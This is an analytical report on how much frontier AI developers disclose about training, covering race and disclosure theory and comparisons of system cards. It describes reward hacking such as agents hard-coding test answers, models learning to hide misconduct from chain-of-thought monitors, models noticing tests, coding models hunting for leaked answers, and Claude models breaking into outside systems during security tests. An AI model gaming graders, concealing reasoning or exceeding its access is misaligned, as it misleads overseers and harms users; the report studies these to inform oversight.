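# The race to artificial general intelligence and what the public is told about how frontier models are trained

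## What goes into training a frontier model, and who gets to know it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and xAI in the United States compete with them, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi) in China. These companies now sell their models largely as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using software tools such as a browser or a terminal. A customer can, for example, ask an agent to repair a program and leave it to work for an hour.

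Several developers are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though their exact definitions differ. AGI is also a selling point. OpenAI promoted its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra as a leap towards it, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

Writers on AI policy call the competition a race when each developer gains by being first and so has reason to sacrifice something else, such as caution or openness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not. Competition can also reduce openness. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted a passage in which Anthropic explains that it has made Claude less effective at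 helping people build frontier models, partly to avoid speeding up the competitors most willing to break its terms. A company that limits its model's help to rivals in this way is unlikely to publish the details of its own training pipeline.

### From raw data to a released agent

Developers build frontier models in stages that overlap in practice. Each stage produces information they could publish, but only some of it would help an outsider judge risk.

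Developers start by gathering text, code, images and recordings, which they then clean and filter. They could disclose where the data came from, how much there was and what they removed. The removals matter most for safety because, as Bengio and colleagues note, researchers have shown that filtering can keep a model from learning dangerous material, such as knowledge about biological threats. OpenAI ticked the highest range for every kind of data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that follows the EU's AI Act. For text, that range is more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company named one dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It stated that it had filtered the data for safety, but not which dangerous subjects, if any, the filter took out. Anthropic called its data a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material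 in its June 2026 system card (a document published with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer could publish the amount of computing used, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the architecture (how the parts of the network fit together). OpenAI published much of this for GPT-3 in 2020, including its 175 billion parameters. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) compared the documents for later generations and found that OpenAI shared less detail as the models came into wider use. Constellation Research reported that OpenAI had announced using more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas for Astra. Yet the section on data and training in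 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no figure for computing or size and nothing on architecture. Architecture is mostly of interest to rivals, but the amount of computing is relevant to safety because it is a rough guide to capability, and some regulators base developers' duties on it.

Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good work, which people or other models write. One form of this is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, so a company's rivals can learn something from its product even if the company publishes nothing. Knowing which models supplied the examples lets outsiders trace where a model's habits may have come from. OpenAI names three of its earlier models as sources of Astra's synthetic data, but does not name the specialised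 internal and third-party models it also used.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do what scored well. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that marks against a list of criteria. Each task takes place in an environment, which determines what actions the model can take and what effects they have. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe, for example, a code repository with a bug to fix and a copy of Airbnb's website on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. A developer could disclose the tasks, the graders and what information the graders had. All three bear on safety, as an example in the next part shows.

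During RL, most current models also learn to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before or while they act. This is useful for safety because a monitor can read it for signs of misconduct. How far anyone can rely on it depends on what the developer rewarded. If the grader scores only the result, the model has little reason to make its reasoning look better than it is. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes the finding that a model penalised directly for bad thoughts can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. It also states that OpenAI put no direct pressure on the chain of thought of those two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download. This helps researchers interpret the models' reasoning, but it doesn't rule out every kind of pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that pressure can also build up indirectly,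 for instance when developers use the chain of thought to find and patch flaws over several training runs, and that a grader can see it by accident. The training section of the Astra card does not say whether Astra's chain of thought was put under pressure, although OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there.

Developers publish far more about testing. The Astra card covers attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, malicious instructions hidden in web pages, conversations with teenagers and much else. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them. But interpreting a test score can require knowing how the model was trained. Six days after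 publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. Tests built after training are better evidence than tests that resemble the training tasks. It also matters whether the model could tell it was being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

Developers use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes use models they never release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) worry most about models that do AI research, generate training data or evaluate other models, since a faulty one could corrupt safety research or its successor's training data. They want developers to disclose how long such models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes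 encryption, monitoring of every internal run in which the model uses tools, and an alignment test that the model must pass before internal use. The card's section on internal deployment gives neither of the figures that Charnock and colleagues want disclosed.

Developers can release the same model in several forms. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software. It released Fable 5, which has the same trained parameters, to everyone, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone who wants to know what the public is using therefore needs to know about the safeguards as well as the model.

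### Why the reward matters to an outsider

Suppose a company trains a coding agent to fix bugs, and one task is a shipping program that shows the wrong delivery dates. The grader runs three tests, each with a different postcode, and awards a point if all three pass. On some attempts the agent corrects the calculation. On others it leaves the calculation alone and adds a few lines that return the right date for those three postcodes. Both kinds of attempt earn the point because the grader checks only the test results, not the code. Training therefore strengthens both, and it strengthens the second kind more often if the agent produces it more often.

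A customer who reads that this agent passes nine out of ten tasks learns little about what it will do to her own program. If she also knew that the grader ran only a few tests and didn't look at the code, she would know to check for hard-coded answers, especially where a real fix was difficult.

Researchers call scoring well without doing the intended task reward hacking, and it happens in real training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined solutions that other researchers had kept because they passed their tests, then used to train an open coding agent. Rajan ran 873 solutions whose code differed from the reference fix and compared their behaviour with that of the fix. In 19.4% of cases the behaviour differed on an input that the bug report described, and a review judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. In a second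 public set, the share of wrong fixes was 5.4%. One accepted solution made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. The reviewers were all AI models, and their estimates for the first set ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, so the precise rate is uncertain. The checks on both sets cost about $73 in model fees. Rajan could run them because the data was public, which means nobody outside a company can do the same for a closed set.

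Better tests would not catch everything. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes an agent that must replace a leaked security key. The agent should not open other services' secrets, and it should check every program that uses the old key before cancelling it. A grader that inspects only the final state cannot detect whether the agent met either requirement.

Outsiders have to infer how a closed model was trained from how it behaves. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current coding models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them searched for it anyway, and Gui concluded that they had learned to do this in training environments that did leak. That is plausible, but a general tendency to try everything when stuck could produce the same behaviour, and only the training records could distinguish between the two explanations.

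Agents raise the stakes in two ways. They act, so a mistake may do harm before a person can step in, and more of their behaviour comes from RL. Developers used to train chatbots almost entirely on material that people had written or rated, which gave outsiders some basis for guessing how a chatbot would behave. An agent's habits depend much more on thousands of artificial tasks that outsiders have never seen. Barber and Denain describe the trade in these environments as largely closed. Developers build many in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and buy others from vendors, who do not always know how the buyer uses them. Their interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, so the industry clearly knows about the problem. The public is told little about this work. In its training summary for Astra, OpenAI writes that it and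 its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", and gives no detail beyond the example of professional knowledge work.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on another model, shows that developers can disclose more. It reports 147 environments, most of them built in-house, sorts them by sector, and says that 30,509 distinct tasks were used in training. The model's developers also plan to release their new environments, which might let outsiders find a bad grader that the counts alone would not reveal.

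Even a developer with complete access to a model and its training data may be unable to explain the model's conduct. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of one fault, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. It found no single cause, but adding training environments designed to teach better conduct reduced the fault. Anthropic has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour. Even so, a list of the environments would not have let an outsider predict these incidents.

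### Who could learn what

Disclosure means releasing particular information to a particular audience. The four audiences that matter here are the public, regulators, outside investigators and rival developers.

The public includes ordinary users, people who build AI products, regulators and outside investigators. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* and found that 28% of ordinary users thought current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products. Regulators can receive information in confidence, and in some places can demand it. Outside investigators include academics and specialist organisations such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts and access to staff for a study of the break-ins. Outside investigators may need more than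 documents. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists expertise, computing power and engineering tools among the things that developers have and outsiders lack.

Any information developers release to the public is also available to their rivals. To address this, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the details, which in some cases would be published after a short delay. The drawback is that the public would have to rely on someone else's account of what the details show.

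The kind of information a developer discloses also matters. Capabilities are what a model can do, and developers advertise them. Methods are how developers made the model, including its data, architecture, tasks and graders. A safety finding is a fact about a model, its training or its conduct that would change an informed outsider's estimate of its risk. Incidents are events in which a model did harm or came close to it. A rival can copy a method but gains much less from reading about an incident, so a company that keeps an incident quiet is more likely to be avoiding embarrassment or legal exposure than protecting itself from competitors.

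However, methods and safety findings are hard to separate. If a developer reports that its grader gave full marks to agents that edited the tests, it warns customers but also reveals something to competitors about how it trains. Much of what outsiders would most like to know about agents is both a safety finding and a detail of method, so a developer that treats all of it as method will withhold safety findings.

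Bengio and colleagues attribute the main gaps in evidence about how developers make these systems to a lack of public information. They find some developers highly transparent, but conclude that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, and least about systems used only inside the companies. Smith and colleagues report that scores on a Stanford index of developers' transparency fell by an average of 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets, but add that withholding information about data can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material. Independent researchers cannot fill the gap by repeating the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at their recent rate,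 the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

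## What theory says about racing and secrecy

Two bodies of theory bear on what developers choose to publish. Race models use game theory to describe how much safety a developer gives up to be first, and how that depends on what rivals know about each other. Disclosure models, which come from economics and accounting, describe when a company that knows something about its product does better to publish it than to keep quiet. These models are usually about sellers and shareholders, so applying them to AI developers requires extra assumptions.

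### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Later writers have extended and criticised the model. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and the others build nothing. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

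A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Enmity here doesn't require hatred, since a company that would lose its whole business to the winner also has a high e.

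Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake only by going below s − D, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to the rival, which is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back as long as

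s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 0.7. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise s to 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.4. The leader could not raise s much higher, because at s = 0.8 the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and it would prefer that to the payoff of 0.4 it gets by conceding.

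The size of the lead matters as much as enmity does. If the lead, D, shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the probability of disaster doubles to 0.8, even though the leader is no less skilled. Anything that helps a rival catch up raises the risk in the same way, so the model is relevant to whether developers should publish their methods.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for a lot compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

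| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the middle column, disaster becomes more likely as the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take large risks if they are evenly matched. Armstrong and colleagues call this a curse of too much information.

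The right-hand column shows that the curse has exceptions. When enmity is lower and skill is rewarded less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Complete ignorance is still safest, but a company that constantly tests its models cannot return to it.

"Information" here covers how capable a rival is, but not how to match it. The result therefore applies to benchmark scores and announcements of progress, but not directly to training recipes or a developer's report that one of its graders was faulty.

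It also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replace that rule with one in which luck also matters. How much a lead improves a competitor's odds depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m increases the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. In most cases a more decisive race is more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier at m = 6, where a competitor whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. Below that point, competitors who know they are level have less to gain from skimping on safety, and one that knows it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

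Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the race. They contrast this with the launch of Sputnik, which publicly showed that a close rival had moved ahead and led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. They offer only four cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Still, the missile race resembles AI development, where companies advertise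 progress that their rivals cannot check and may not feel able to ignore.

Nobody knows how much a lead in the AI race improves a lab's chance of winning. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize. Gan did not estimate the underlying value from the market, but chose it so that the labs in the model would put half their computing power into research.

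Several companies now sell frontier models at once, so the assumption of a single winner is wrong for today's industry. Dropping that assumption doesn't necessarily make the race look safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each competitor's precautions then protect it less, because part of the risk comes from the other, so each takes fewer precautions. At maximum enmity, and when neither competitor knows its own or the other's capabilities, splitting the risk equally can halve the level of safety that both choose.

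Secrecy looks worse in a race that lasts long enough for rivals to react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can hold each other to a safe pace if each threatens to race permanently once it sees the other speed up. Now suppose a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. If the safe pace is half full speed and the lag is six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

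The effect of that lag depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race even when the lag is very short. If the danger is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace at any lag. At levels in between, restraint is possible only if the lag is short, which makes secret internal models a threat to cooperation. Even where restraint is possible, both firms may still race.

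Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of the one Armstrong and colleagues reached in 2013. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond over time, so they can use the same information to enforce a bargain. Which model better fits AI companies depends on whether they have a bargain to enforce and how closely they can observe each other.

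Another group of models concerns information about safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams advance over many rounds, and those that ignore precautions go faster, save money and risk a setback of their own. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that outsiders find out and refuse the product. Suppose two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and one doubles its speed by dropping precautions. It takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. If it has a one-in-four chance of exposure, its expected share falls back to half, and its only remaining advantage is the money it saved. Secrecy about safety lapses lowers the chance of exposure, so in this model it makes dropping precautions more profitable.

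### People playing the race

Few experiments have tested these ideas on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

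The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. When a player was level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

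The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

Both players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding any of this would have made them more careful. The players' responsiveness to each other could be an argument for either secrecy or openness, because players who copy visible recklessness may also copy visible caution. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency among the policies that might help, but did not test it. In their game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas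 Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with a disaster that everyone suffers.

No experiment on AI races appears to have varied how much the players know about each other, even though the theories differ most on this point. Language models would be cheaper to use as players than people, but they are a poor substitute. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that models could recall the rules of such a game and still lose track of its state, and that presenting the game in a different but equivalent way could change how they played.

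### Why a company might keep quiet

The race models fix in advance what each competitor knows, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that real competitors often choose what to reveal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. The economics of disclosure offers a possible mechanism, although it starts from a case in which secrecy should not last.

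Suppose each developer's product has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Developers know their own product's quality and can prove it at no cost, while buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If nobody disclosed anything, buyers would pay 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose too, and the average would fall to 0.125. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until every developer except the very worst has a reason to disclose. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), worked out the argument.

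Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that some firms will stay silent if disclosure is costly. Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from zero, disclosure costs k, and a developer of quality t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Developers below t stay silent, so buyers value a silent developer's product at that group's average, t/2. A developer at t that discloses gets t − k. Setting the two equal gives t = 2k, so developers with quality below 2k stay silent.

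If k is 0.2, the worst 40% of developers stay silent. If k is 0.5, they all do, because even a perfect developer would have only 0.5 left after paying the cost, the same as it would earn by staying silent. Buyers also value silent developers more as k rises, at 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. When k is 0.5, a developer with a terrible product can pass for an average one, because better developers also stay silent to avoid the cost.

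Disclosure can hurt a developer by helping its competitors, even if it costs no money. A race increases this harm, because a detail about data or graders is worth more to a rival when a small improvement could decide who leads. Physics may provide a precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that scientists in several countries published important results on nuclear fission, and that American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, as a bomb came to look more achievable. The war in Europe could explain that change just as well.

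Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputations. A company that keeps everything secret may therefore find it harder to hire the best people.

This is only an illustration when applied to AI, because nobody can place a frontier model's quality on a single scale from 0 to 1, and the values of k above were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The comparison is still useful because k differs so much between kinds of information. Publishing a high benchmark score does a developer little harm and attracts customers. Giving away a training method may do it serious harm. An incident report gives rivals little to copy, so k should be small and the pressure to disclose strong.

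Even when disclosure would do it little harm, a company may keep quiet if the audience doesn't know whether it has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye made the general point in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If disclosure is again free, but buyers believe that only half of developers have run a particular test, a developer that ran it and did badly can hide among those that never ran it. On the same 0-to-1 scale, every developer that scored below about 0.41 stays silent. Dye's model fits safety findings better than the basic model does, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company looked for a problem.

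Unraveling also requires claims that the audience can verify. If a careless company can say the same things as a careful one, the careful one gains nothing by saying them. Verification can require few resources, as Rajan's checks on public coding tasks did, but only where outsiders have the data. An outside evaluator with access to the company could make its claims more believable, although granting access has some of the same drawbacks as disclosure.

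Finally, buyers have to notice silence and draw the right conclusion. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players tended to reveal good information and hide bad information, as the theory predicts, but the players receiving the information were not suspicious enough of silence. The experiment was not about AI, but there is little reason to expect chatbot users to be more suspicious, since most would have to read a long system card to discover that something was missing from it.

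### Openness about what?

Bostrom wrote at a time when leading AI companies published much more of their research than they do now. He saw that the case for openness depends on what a developer is open about.

Bostrom is most worried about openness in science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, and more of them end up close to the front. The leader might then be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by someone less careful. Shrinking D has the same effect in the race between two teams.

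Having more competitors near the front of the race may itself be dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, the firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

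Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about a much more extreme kind of openness. If every lab published every capability finding at once, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so it would have to account for the whole increase in risk. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%, and complete openness would slow the labs to the same pace. The starting figures come largely from a published scenario and are not forecasts.

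Bostrom and Gan disagree less than it seems. A company that publishes late, or withholds its best work, keeps rivals close behind but still leaves a lead to compete for. Gan names delays and private research as two ways real releases fall short of the ideal, and adds that findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A developer deciding today whether to publish one more training method is much closer to Bostrom's case. Bostrom adds that early openness may do little harm, since the information would have spread anyway before the dangerous stage. But a company that can stop sharing later has not made a credible promise to share.

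Openness about capabilities has more mixed effects. Bostrom expects it to help governments and the public prepare, but accepts that it could intensify the race. This uncertainty is consistent with the race models, in which news that a rival is close can cause a scramble if the race is highly decisive, but can also support an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress through an evaluator, such as METR, working inside the company. For their mechanism to work, the evaluator would have to tell rivals if a firm had sped up. A confidential report to a regulator would help only if the regulator could act on it.

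Bostrom thinks that sharing safety techniques and information about risks is clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He argues that developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because it soon becomes obvious when a system doesn't work, so outside criticism is especially valuable for safety. He also favours openness about goals and governance. If rivals expect to share in the benefits of someone else's success, which lowers e in the two-team race, they have less reason to put speed before safety.

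His condition about not revealing too much else is hard to meet for agents, since so many of their safety findings are also details of method. Still, a developer whose grader rewarded fake bug fixes can choose how much to publish. Publishing the full set of tasks and graders could help a rival build a better agent and narrow the developer's lead. Publishing the agent's improved score would mainly show rivals how far ahead the developer was. A short warning that the grader had accepted fake fixes would alert customers and reveal much less than the tasks and graders would, so competition can be a good reason to withhold the tasks but not the warning.

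## What developers withhold and the reasons they give

When OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, it was publishing most of its research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Several years later, it began publishing less. The charter presents competition only as a danger. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for precautions. It promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

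In 2020 OpenAI was still open about its methods. Its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the number of parameters and layers, the amount of computing, and the share of the training text that came from each of five sources. It described two of those sources, Books1 and Books2, only as collections of books from the internet.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives very little information about how the model was trained. It says that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the usual design for language models), that its training data was partly public and partly licensed, and that OpenAI fine-tuned it using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method. Its stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

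OpenAI did not disclose how much computing it used to train GPT-4, even when it reported a result that depended on that figure. It had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. Its graphs of these predictions show each model's computing as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much computing GPT-4 took. OpenAI did disclose that parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data and that it had left out those scores for this reason. This disclosure helps people compare models without giving rivals anything to copy.

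Outsiders had to guess at the details of GPT-4 that OpenAI withheld. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimates that a conventional model of the size GPT-4's scaling graph seemed to imply would have needed about 60 times as much text as was available for GPT-3. The paper therefore suggests that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token.

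Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was a more salient reason for withholding information than safety, though he expected this to change as models became more capable. Safety is the more flattering reason, so his answer is good evidence that he believed competition was the main motive. He also cited competition as the reason for withholding the training data, which he regarded as a form of technology.

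### What the current documents contain

The table compares what four developers have each disclosed about a recent model. The entries for Astra draw on OpenAI's system card, EU training summary and launch announcement.

| | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Size ranges; one named dataset | "Proprietary mix"; one named web crawler | Types of data and source | 15.5 trillion tokens |
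| Computing | More than 100,000 chips; no total | Not given | Type of chip; no total | Outsiders can estimate it |
| Architecture | Not given | Not given | Mixture of experts; no size | Mixture of experts; 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion active |
| Reinforcement learning | General account of learning to reason | A review of faults, but no description of the tasks | Broad kinds of problem | Outline of how the developer made tasks and environments |

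Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long, but less than one page covers training data and process. Anthropic's only description of what followed pretraining is that the model "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant that follows the company's stated values. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic advertised that its next model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the training section of that model's card and those of earlier cards.

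Yet the Fable 5.1 card also has about seven pages on problems in training, including how often the model mentioned its grader while reasoning, and cases of reward hacking and lying in RL environments. Anthropic did not publish the environments themselves, which shows that a developer can report such problems while keeping its environments private. But without the environments, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it looked in the right places.

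OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment partly to changes in the pretraining data and in how it graded the model during RL, but the card's section on training describes neither change. OpenAI discloses more in the EU form, though not always the information requested. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it listed kinds of site, such as technical repositories and document-sharing services. AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin that scores these forms, marked down Google's form for its open-weight model Gemma 4, mainly because Google gave general answers where detail is required. The lab also found that the form was nearly the same as the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

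Google has become more open in at least one respect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) opens with a statement that it contains more essential information than previous cards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the company's newest top model, has about a page on training, in a chapter on safety measures.

Moonshot AI discloses far more. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both the number of active parameters, meaning those that work on any one token, and the number of tokens. An outsider can therefore estimate the computing used in pretraining. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

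6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Kimi K2's pretraining used an estimated less than a third of that, not counting reinforcement learning. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same estimate for Astra, because the company has disclosed only a minimum number of training tokens and no parameter count.

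Moonshot has kept up the practice as its models have improved. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the model was trained on text and images together and how it divides a task among agents working in parallel. The report on Kimi K3, released in July 2026, covers architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation in 47 pages, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. K3 was then fourth of 580 models on one independent index, with a score of 57.1 against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot also argued that open developers had concentrated on RL and inference-time compute and had done too little to scale up pretraining.

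Anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture, so Moonshot gives up little by describing it. Disclosing the data and the training method is a better test of openness, and other open-weight developers often fail it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as quite opaque even though their weights were public.

### Late and missing documents

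Meta published a long technical report on Llama 3 in 2024 but released Llama 4 in April 2025 without one, as Stanford HAI notes. The omission kept outsiders from learning how Meta had chosen its data and trained the model. It can't have been meant to hide the architecture, because Meta let people download the weights.

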